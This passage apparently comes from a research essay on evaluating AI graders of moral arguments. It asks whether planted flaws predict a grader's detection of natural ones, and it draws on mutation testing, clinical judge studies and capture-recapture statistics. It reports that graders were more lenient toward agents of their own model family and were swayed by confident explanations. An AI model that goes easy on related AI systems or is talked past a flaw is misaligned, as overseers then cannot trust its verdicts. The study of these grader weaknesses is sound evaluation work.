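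Research on software suggests that little follows from this. For 397 real bugs from five Java projects, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, searched for chains of standard mutations that would turn the corrected code back into the faulty code. They concluded that programmers' code seems to be almost correct, but that the standard mutations can't reliably recreate the bugs, mainly because they don't add new function calls or blocks of code. Similarly, an argument can be one sentence away from sound and still have a flaw that none of the researcher's rules for planting flaws would produce.

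### Flaws made of sound parts

A flaw in an argument need not be a combination of smaller flaws. Philosophers have long made a similar point about value. *The Significance of Value Additivity* cites G. E. Moore's warning that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and gives the example of brilliant footballers who lose to mediocre players with better teamwork.

Suppose Mia has mentioned that Karim can't afford an extra £75. A reply says that nobody should pay more than they can afford, and later suggests that Mia and Karim split the £150 equally. Many people would accept either sentence on its own in an argument about rent. But given what Mia said, the two sentences conflict, and a grader that checks one sentence at a time could miss the conflict.

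The late-fee function with two £30 limits had the same structure, since deleting either limit alone was harmless but deleting both caused a bug. Gopinath and colleagues count some combinations that can't be separated as new simple faults. A defender of the coupling argument could likewise count conflicting advice, or leaving out a flatmate, as a simple flaw. But the researcher would have to plant that flaw as well. Coupling was useful because testers didn't have to think of every kind of fault in advance, and that advantage is lost under this defence.

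### A grader can be persuaded

A software test runs the program and compares its output with the correct output, so a reassuring comment next to the faulty line doesn't affect the result. But a grader reads the argument, so the text around a flaw can affect whether the grader notices it.

The theory of composite faults is the best theoretical support for coupling, but it applies poorly to moral arguments. In the theory, a second fault rarely hides the first because it has to produce exactly the right output, whereas the text around a flaw in a moral argument only has to reassure the grader. Even in its original setting, the theory gives little assurance when there are only two possible outputs, as there are for a grader that looks only at the verdict.

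Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested how the surrounding text affects human readers by asking language models to add emotional language to fallacious arguments without changing the reasoning. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them, and a model added a sentence about the joy of watching them play. Compared with the original versions, readers were 5.5 per cent less accurate at judging whether an argument was fallacious, and their score for identifying the type of fallacy was 14.5 per cent lower. These effects are modest, and altered reasoning could explain part of them, since an earlier check found that the models had changed the reasoning in about a tenth of cases.

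Language models may sound trustworthy without adding emotion. If training has taught them only the style of mature moral reasoning, as *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests, a grader that treats polished moral language as a sign of careful thought will score weak models too highly.

A second flaw could also make the first easier to find, because a grader that has spotted one mistake may check the rest more closely. Determining which effect is stronger would require planting the same flaws separately and together.

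### A false premise and a valid step

Coupling is most plausible when a false premise leads to a bad conclusion through a valid step. Suppose a reply tells Mia:

> Karim has already said that he is happy to pay more. If he is happy to pay more, you do him no wrong by agreeing. So you do him no wrong by agreeing.

Nobody has asked Karim, so the first sentence is false, and the conclusion follows from it. A grader that checks every factual claim against the dilemma will catch the false premise whether or not the inference after it is valid. For such a grader, planted false premises should be a decent guide to how well it handles longer arguments that rest on false premises.

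### A missing flatmate

Coupling gives no such assurance about the reply that leaves out Karim. Every sentence in that reply could be true and relevant, and every inference acceptable. A grader could therefore catch every false premise and equivocation that a researcher plants and still find nothing to object to in it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why omissions are hard to review. A reviewer can challenge a wrong item because it is there in the text, but has to think of a missing item before challenging it. When language models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, they noticed planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Subtracting the false alarms on correct lists left detection rates of 30 per cent for wrong entries and 9 per cent for omissions, and the rate for omissions was not clearly above zero.

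The same thing happens with prose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 495 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one flawed copy. The copy left out a fact from the consultation in 293 pairs and contained something false or altered in the other 202. Eight versions of a language-model grader compared each note with the transcript. They scored the flawed copy lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when it had added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it left something out. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

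Results also depend on how completely a fact is omitted. The best of the eight versions ordered 69 per cent of pairs correctly when the researchers had removed every trace of the fact, but only 53 per cent when another part of the note still stated it. The remaining mention makes the omission less serious, but it also means that deleting one of two references to Karim creates a different test from deleting both.

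Human graders may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing draft messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison with the language models is only suggestive.

### Planted faults in clinical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the November 2026 study of AI agents that work with patients' records, planted eight types of fault. It started with 193 correct records of what an agent had done and made 416 copies with one fault each. Six open models judged the originals and the copies separately. The main measure is paired discrimination:

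Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their originals flagged

A grader that flags everything therefore scores 0. Here are the shares of faulty copies flagged, in per cent, when the graders saw the full record. The last column is for a program that applies fixed rules:

| Planted fault | Six models, on average | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 93 | 100 |
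| Wrong unit | 99 | 30 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95 | 0 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95 | 100 |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 80 | 100 |
| Decision that ignores a laboratory result | 78 | 100 |
| Misreported value | 49 | 70 |

Missing steps were harder for the models than wrong doses or codes, as measured by paired discrimination (Δ). Δ was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the other four types. This was the opposite of the study's prediction.

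But the table shows that the models flagged 95 per cent of the records with a skipped laboratory check, the same share as for wrong codes. Since Δ for skipped checks was at most 0.74, the models must also have flagged at least 21 per cent of the correct originals, so their problem with skipped checks was mostly false alarms.

The hardest fault was a misreported value, which is a false claim rather than an omission. The grader could check it against the record, much like the claim that Karim is happy to pay. In nine of 40 reviewed "safe" verdicts, the explanation acknowledged that the value contradicted the record, so the grader had seen the fault and passed the record anyway. Showing the graders the agent's own reasoning lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, as one would expect if a confident explanation can persuade a grader.

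The study also found that the models flagged faults 10 percentage points less often in work by agents from their own model family than in work by other agents. Because the faults were planted, this difference can only measure leniency, and it is weak evidence even of that, since the comparison was exploratory and the difference disappeared after accounting for the type of fault.

Each copy had only one fault, so the results show that some flaws are harder than others but don't test whether graders catch combinations.

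### Weights that shift between dilemmas

Suppose a model tells Mia that Jo's need matters more than equal treatment. A few months later, Karim's employer cuts his hours, and the model tells Mia that equal treatment matters more than Karim's need. If nothing relevant has changed, the two replies are inconsistent, but a grader that reads only one of them can't detect this.

The clinical study states as a general rule that if a fault changes nothing the grader sees, the expected Δ is zero. When the six models saw only an agent's final answer, their Δ for faults that didn't affect that answer was −0.01. They still flagged 56 per cent of the correct records, so their raw detection rate would have looked reasonably good.

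Even a grader that compares two answers at a time can miss an inconsistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model judges that attacking target A is morally worse than attacking B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The model could give a good reason for each judgement. Any two of these judgements are consistent, but all three together form a cycle.

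Wasson and colleagues repeatedly asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, drawing the pairs from categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. A single ranking of the categories could explain 36 of the 60 sets of choices, but only 8 under a stricter test that required the model to pick the higher-ranked violation with at least 90 per cent probability every time. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models answered without reasoning first, so they may be more consistent when they write out an argument.

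Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, did use written answers. They gave three fairly small open models three versions of each scenario within a single moral theory, translated the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and scenario. The versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been reasonable.

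People's moral judgements also depend on context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several factors that affect them, including how close the people involved are. If Jo is Mia's oldest friend and Karim moved in last week, Mia may owe Jo more. A researcher who plants a shift in weights therefore has to show that nothing relevant differs between the two cases, and the grader has to see both.

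### Flaws that depend on a moral theory

Equivalent mutants are changed programs that aren't faulty. Moral arguments have a counterpart to them, because a change can make an argument worse according to one moral theory but not another.

Suppose an argument says that a doctor may give a dying patient a strong painkiller that could shorten her life, because it will spare her great suffering and because the doctor intends only to relieve her pain. A researcher then deletes the part about intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains the principle that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end when they may not cause it as a means to that end. Anyone who accepts this principle will find a gap in the shortened argument, as will a Kantian who judges an act by the principle on which the person acts. A utilitarian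 judges the act by its outcomes and so may consider the deleted part irrelevant.

The rest of the argument also matters. If the doctor's intention had been the only reason given, deleting it would leave the conclusion unsupported, and the utilitarian should object too.

Planted flaws that only some moral theories count as flaws can distort a comparison between graders. Suppose a researcher plants 40 flaws, 10 of which are flaws only on a Kantian view. A Kantian and a utilitarian each catch 27 of the 30 flaws that both theories recognise, or 90 per cent. The Kantian also catches 9 of the other 10 and the utilitarian catches none, so their overall scores are 90 and 67.5 per cent. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about ethics.

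Equivalent mutants are a smaller problem in software. Wang and colleagues describe their share as typically negligible and include them when calculating scores. A mutant also either behaves differently from the original program or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. But the Kantian and the utilitarian already agree about what the text of the doctor's argument says, so studying it more closely won't settle whether the deletion was a flaw.

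A researcher can leave such flaws out, or tell the grader which theory to apply. Telling the grader makes it clearer whether each one counts as a flaw, but the test then measures how well the grader applies that theory when instructed to.

### Planted flaws as a minimum test

The best case for planting flaws doesn't depend on the coupling argument. Contradictions and formal fallacies are flaws on any moral theory. Suppose a reply tells Mia, "If Karim objects, you should refuse. He doesn't object, so you should agree." A Kantian and a utilitarian can agree that the conclusion doesn't follow, since Mia could have other reasons to refuse. A grader that often misses such flaws fails a minimum test, and the researcher can find this out without collecting any natural flaws.

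The researcher has to plant these flaws carefully, because people often say "if" when they mean "only if", and on that reading the reply is valid. The researcher could rule out that reading by having the reply mention another possible reason to refuse.

The pass mark also needs to allow for occasional misses. A good grader that catches 95 per cent of contradictions will miss at least one out of 20 about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so requiring a perfect score would reject most graders this good. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, the good grader fails less than 2 per cent of the time, and a poor one that catches only 60 per cent passes less than 2 per cent of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent.

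A pass doesn't show that a grader will notice a missing flatmate. A failure doesn't show that it won't, either. Fox and colleagues got much better results on omissions when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. These are the shares of pairs that three of their methods ordered correctly, in per cent:

| Method | Added or altered content | Omissions |
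|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole note (best of the eight versions) | 93.9 | 63.4 |
| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 66.1 | 79.5 |
| One prompt to list and check the facts, with time to reason | 97.8 | 67.0 |

The method with separate steps was the worst of the three at catching added or altered content and the best at catching omissions. This makes sense, because working through the facts in the transcript does not direct a grader to anything the note has made up. A simpler recipe based on the same idea showed a similar pattern, with 71 per cent for added or altered content and 81 per cent for omissions. A grader of moral arguments that starts by listing everyone the decision affects might likewise notice that Karim is missing but overlook an equivocation on "fair".

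A grader can also fail because the test measures the wrong thing. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks about arguments, describes a case in which Llama 3.3 70B labeled an argument a false dilemma when the answer key listed appeal to emotion. The model had focused on the argument's two extreme options, and an argument can contain both fallacies. A minimum test should therefore have the grader explain what is wrong with the argument and accept any correct explanation, whatever the grader calls the fallacy.

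In the clinical study, the rule-based checker caught none of the 60 wrong codes, so a minimum test based on them would have rejected it. Yet it caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks, while the benchmark's own grader caught none of them. Adding the checker to a majority vote of the six models raised the share of planted faults detected from 87 to 97 per cent. Failing a minimum test is a good reason not to use a grader alone, but it may still be useful alongside others with different weaknesses.

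## How to test planted moral flaws against natural ones

Nobody appears to have published a study that gives the same graders both planted and natural flaws in moral arguments.

Research on fake citations provides an example of the basic comparison. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, tested the detector GPTZero on citations that the researchers falsified and on a separate set of real-world fakes. GPTZero caught 1,809 of the 2,500 planted fakes and 338 of the 467 real-world ones, or 72.4 per cent of each. With samples of this size, the true rates could differ by about 4 points in either direction. The result covers only one detector, so it can't show whether planted fakes would rank several detectors correctly.

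A moral version would be harder, because nobody can look up whether an argument is flawed.

### Natural flaws, planted flaws and clean controls

The study would start by collecting answers to new dilemmas from several language models, because a grader may be good at catching one model's flaws and poor at catching another's. The stories that Kilov and colleagues wrote are a good template for the dilemmas, since models did worse at picking out what mattered when irrelevant details surrounded it.

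Experts in ethics then mark the flaws in every answer without seeing what any grader reported. *HalluPeer* took this precaution with peer reviews, and its two experts found fewer than two false statements per hundred, so finding 400 would have meant reading about 23,000 reviews. Flaws in moral arguments are probably much more common, but reading the answers would still take the most effort.

For the planted set, the researchers take answers that the experts judged sound, match them to the naturally flawed ones by dilemma, model and length, and put one flaw into each. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly put one error into each of 42 otherwise correct chains of reasoning, with a check by hand that it was the only one. For moral arguments, a second expert should also confirm that the change is a flaw on any moral theory, or record which theories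 would count it as one.

Measuring false alarms also requires clean controls, which are sound, unaltered answers. Experts have to check these too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five in each of 30 pieces of work, and counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it correctly described an error that was already there.

Automatic scoring in the same study could credit a grader for pointing to the right place but describing the wrong problem, because a finding needed only 2 points to count as a detection and naming the right line was worth 3. The omission of Karim has no line to point to. People who don't know which flaws are planted should therefore decide whether a grader's comment identifies the flaw.

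Experts could also write a minimal repair for each natural flaw, such as a sentence advising Mia to ask Karim first. A grader would get credit only if it objected to the flawed version and not to the repaired one. *EngTrace* applies this rule to planted defects, and writing repairs would allow the same rule to be used for natural ones.

### How many flaws the experts miss

Even careful experts miss many flaws. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that software inspections catch 57 per cent of defects on average. If two panels of experts search the same answers separately, researchers can use the two-tester method described earlier to estimate how many flaws both panels missed.

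Suppose the first panel finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 20 in common:

| | Second panel found it | Second panel missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First panel found it | 20 | 20 |
| First panel missed it | 10 | unknown |

The first panel found two thirds of the second panel's flaws, which suggests a total of 60. With n₁ and n₂ for the two panels' counts and m for the overlap, the estimate is

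N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The panels found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 remain. This formula can be biased in small samples, and a version by the statistician Chapman corrects for that:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 / 21 − 1 ≈ 59.5

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 kinds of two-person inspection and found that Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a document needed another inspection. Even under ideal conditions, the estimate of 60 flaws has a margin of error of about 10.

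Under ideal conditions, the panels find flaws independently and all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the answers contain 30 obvious flaws and 120 subtle ones. Each panel finds 24 of the obvious flaws. The first panel also finds 16 subtle ones, and the second finds 6. If they search independently, about 19 obvious flaws and one subtle flaw will be on both lists. The counts are again 40, 30 and 20, but there are 150 flaws, not 60.

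Panels that share a moral outlook will also find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate could be too high if the panels have opposite outlooks and find few of the same flaws. If a Kantian panel and a utilitarian panel had only 10 flaws in common, the formula would give an estimate of 120.

Mistaken objections also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, shows that when one list is complete and correct and the other contains false entries, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the second list's precision. Similarly, if 6 of the second panel's 30 flaws were not flaws and the first panel hadn't marked them, the estimate should have been 40 × 24 / 20 = 48.

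More than two lists would help. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several estimators on real inspections of requirements documents. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were rather inaccurate, and they tended to be too low. The researchers recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds to the D flaws already found a share of the f₁ flaws that only one of k inspectors found:

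N = D + f₁(k − 1) / k

If six philosophers working alone find 50 different flaws, including 18 that only one person noticed, the estimated total is 50 + 18 × 5/6 = 65. A study could therefore have the members of each panel work alone and keep their lists separate.

Language models could easily produce extra lists, but those lists would not be independent of each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

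Models could still suggest flaws for the experts to accept or reject. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, 371 of the points found only in models' checklists were about separating facts from assumptions, as were 55 of the points found only in philosophers' checklists. For general duties and rights, the counts were 31 for models and 101 for philosophers. The models that suggest flaws should not be among the graders, and the experts should finish their own lists before seeing the suggestions.

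### Questions that expose hidden flaws

Some flaws appear only when someone challenges the argument. Henselmans and colleagues asked models critical questions about the models' own arguments. These questions are standard challenges that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues matched to common types of argument. A language model identified each argument's type and adapted that type's questions to the dilemma.

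The reply that leaves out Karim argues for an action by appealing to a value, that friends should be able to rely on each other. Around 70 per cent of the arguments in the study were of this type. A critical question might be whether the plan has side effects that count against it. If the model answers that there are none because Mia can afford the money, this shows that it overlooked Karim. If it answers that Karim would have to pay too, it can recognise the problem when challenged, although the original reply still left him out. The question shouldn't mention Karim, because that would point the model to the omission.

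The method exposed 144 cases, about 2 per cent of those scored, in which a model contradicted or abandoned its original argument. Most failures were milder. Challenged models often weakened their claims with words like "might" and "perhaps". The researchers say their scores can't distinguish a fair concession from an evasion.

A poor defence therefore doesn't prove that the original argument was flawed, and a good defence may repair a flawed one. The proposed study would use critical questions only to identify possible flaws. The experts would then decide whether each flaw was present in the original reply. If a flaw appears only in the model's later answers, a grader that read just the reply hasn't missed it.

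### How large the sample should be

If a grader catches a share p of n natural flaws, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a detection rate of 42 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 flaws and about 5 with 400. With 400 flaws, the true rate is probably between 37 and 47 per cent. Either sample would be large enough to rule out the 82 per cent that Grader A achieved on planted flaws in the earlier example.

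Ranking two graders takes more flaws. Graders A and B caught 42 and 50 per cent of the natural flaws in that example. Suppose B alone caught 19 per cent of the flaws, A alone caught 11 per cent, and the two graders agreed on the rest. With 100 flaws, B's lead of 8 points has a margin of about 11 points, so A could really be better. With 400 flaws, the margin is about 5 points, so B's lead is clear.

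These margins are correct only if each flaw is a separate piece of evidence. A grader that reads 100 flaws ten times has still been tested on only 100 flaws, which is why Alharbi grouped all the judgments about the same planted error in the analysis. Flaws from the same dilemma may also be alike. If 400 flaws come from 100 dilemmas, four from each, and the results within a dilemma have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 250 independent flaws. The margin for a 42 per cent rate is then about 6 percentage points.

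With few graders, the test gives only a rough estimate of the correlation between planted and natural detection rates. If the correlation is 0.8 across six graders, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. With 20 graders, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. The graders should differ in more than their prompts, because the detection rates of several versions of one model will tend to rise and fall together.

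### Making planted flaws more predictive

Once researchers have the natural sample, they can use it to compare ways of planting flaws. They could make a batch with each method and see which gives detection rates and rankings closest to those from the natural sample.

One method is to transplant natural flaws. If a model's reply to Mia leaves out Karim, the researcher can take a sound reply to the same dilemma, replace its advice with the flawed passage, and delete any remaining references to Karim. The flaw then appears in a dilemma where a model actually made it. Transplanting the flaw into a different dilemma, such as one about siblings who share the cost of a parent's care, would produce more test items but might make the omission easier to notice. In both cases, researchers can transplant only flaws that someone has already found.

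Researchers can also plant each type of flaw as often as it occurs naturally. This corrects the mix of types but not the differences between planted and natural flaws of the same type. In Wu and colleagues' error-injection experiment, models missed many natural errors even though the planted ones had included nearly all of them. Whoever plants the flaws also needs to be told the natural frequencies. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, cite a study in which language models produced a realistic mix of student bugs only after receiving descriptions of common errors and their typical frequencies.

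Adversarial selection means keeping the flaws that are hard for a grader to catch, as OpenAI's contractors did with planted bugs. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of it to natural errors in maths solutions. A grader checked each solution several times, and experts mainly annotated the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed. If five of eight checks pick the same step as the first error, the consistency score is 5/8. This directs expert time towards difficult cases, but it can miss flaws that the grader consistently overlooks. A grader that passes the reply without Karim eight times out of eight has a perfect consistency score. *OPV* therefore also included a small share of high-consistency solutions.

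Adversarial selection suits a test meant to separate strong graders, as long as a grader that isn't being tested makes the selection. It is unsuitable for estimating how often graders detect natural flaws.

Language models can also write the flaws. For *FormalRx* (2026), a dataset about translating mathematical statements into a formal language, Claude Sonnet 4 used a list of error types to turn 17,000 correct translations into about 70,000 faulty ones. The compiler rejected about 14,000 of these and a second model rejected about 3,500 more, leaving 52,521. Moral arguments have no compiler, so the second model would have to do all the checking, and it might discard the flaws that models find hardest to recognise.

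Model-written flaws may be harder to catch than simple edits. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of fake citations, GPT-5.1 detected 85 per cent of the citations made by altering real ones and 66 per cent of those generated by a language model.

### Whether experts can tell planted flaws from real ones

An indistinguishability test mixes planted and natural flaws and has experts guess which is which. Keramati and colleagues ran one with faulty Java programs, some written by students and the rest by Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Two of the researchers judged 401 programs without knowing the source and mistook 164 of the 196 model-written ones (83.7 per cent) for students' work.

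Keramati and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of error are functionally indistinguishable. The 84 per cent figure alone can't establish this, because they don't report what share of the students' programs the judges attributed to students. If that share was also about 84 per cent, the judges couldn't tell the two apart, but if it was 98 per cent, the judges would have been right about 57 per cent of the time on an evenly split sample, which is better than guessing.

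Other results from the same test show differences. On a five-point scale of how authentic the error seemed, the model's programs averaged 4.27 and the students' 3.78, so the imitations looked more real than the real ones. The mix of errors also differed. These are the shares of programs with some of the types, in per cent:

| Main error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9 | 46.4 |
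| Boundary error, such as being off by one | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Misunderstanding of the task or method | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| No single named type | 28.3 | 7.1 |

The last row includes programs with several faults at once. Students write such programs, but the researchers told the models to make exactly one logical error per program. Errors also scored higher on the authenticity scale if they looked like a single clear misconception.

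Planted flaws could be easier to catch than natural ones even if experts can't tell the two apart. Suppose half of the natural flaws in moral arguments are obvious and half are subtle, while all the planted ones are obvious and look just like the obvious natural ones. Experts who don't know what share of natural flaws are subtle would have no reason to call any of these flaws planted. But a grader that catches 90 per cent of obvious flaws and 30 per cent of subtle ones would catch 90 per cent of the planted flaws and only 60 per cent of the natural ones.

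Even if experts can tell planted flaws from natural ones, graders may still detect both at the same rate. The experts might recognise planted passages by their punctuation, which may have no effect on whether a grader notices the flaw.

With small samples, a test may also miss a real difference between planted and natural flaws. *HALLMARK* compared the title length, number of authors and year of naturally occurring and artificial fake citations. It found no significant difference for six of nine types, but warns that such tests can't show whether the two groups are similar or there is too little data to tell them apart.

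The direct test is to decide how large a difference in detection rates would be acceptable, then compare the rates for planted and natural flaws. With 400 flaws of each kind and detection rates near 42 per cent, the difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. To conclude that the rates agree to within 10 points, the researchers would need to observe a gap of no more than about 3 points.

### Natural samples expire

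A set of natural flaws represents only the mistakes of the models that made them. Newer models may stop making mistakes such as forgetting a flatmate and start making ones that are harder to see. A grader's score on the old set would then overstate how well it catches the newer models' mistakes.

Wu, Kong and colleagues report signs of this in mathematics. They tested graders on ProcessBench, an older set of solutions by models that didn't reason at length before answering, and on their own OPV-Bench. These are three graders' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for judging whether a solution contained any error:

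| Grader | ProcessBench | OPV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 94.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 92.9 | 76.3 |

The researchers say the scores dropped because newer reasoning models make subtler errors, while older models made more elementary ones. That is probably part of the reason, but OPV-Bench also covers a wider range of problems, and its solutions came from a pool that experts had annotated mostly because an earlier grader was uncertain about them. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the drop is due to newer models.

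The ranking also changed, with Qwen3-Max-Preview moving from last to first. The gaps are small, but all three graders score so highly on ProcessBench that it can hardly separate them.

For moral arguments, researchers would need to record which models wrote the answers and collect new flaws when those models change. The new sample can be smaller than the first if researchers only want to detect a large shift. If a grader caught 42 per cent of 400 old flaws and 25 per cent of 100 new ones, the drop of 17 points would exceed its margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to show that the old rate no longer applies.
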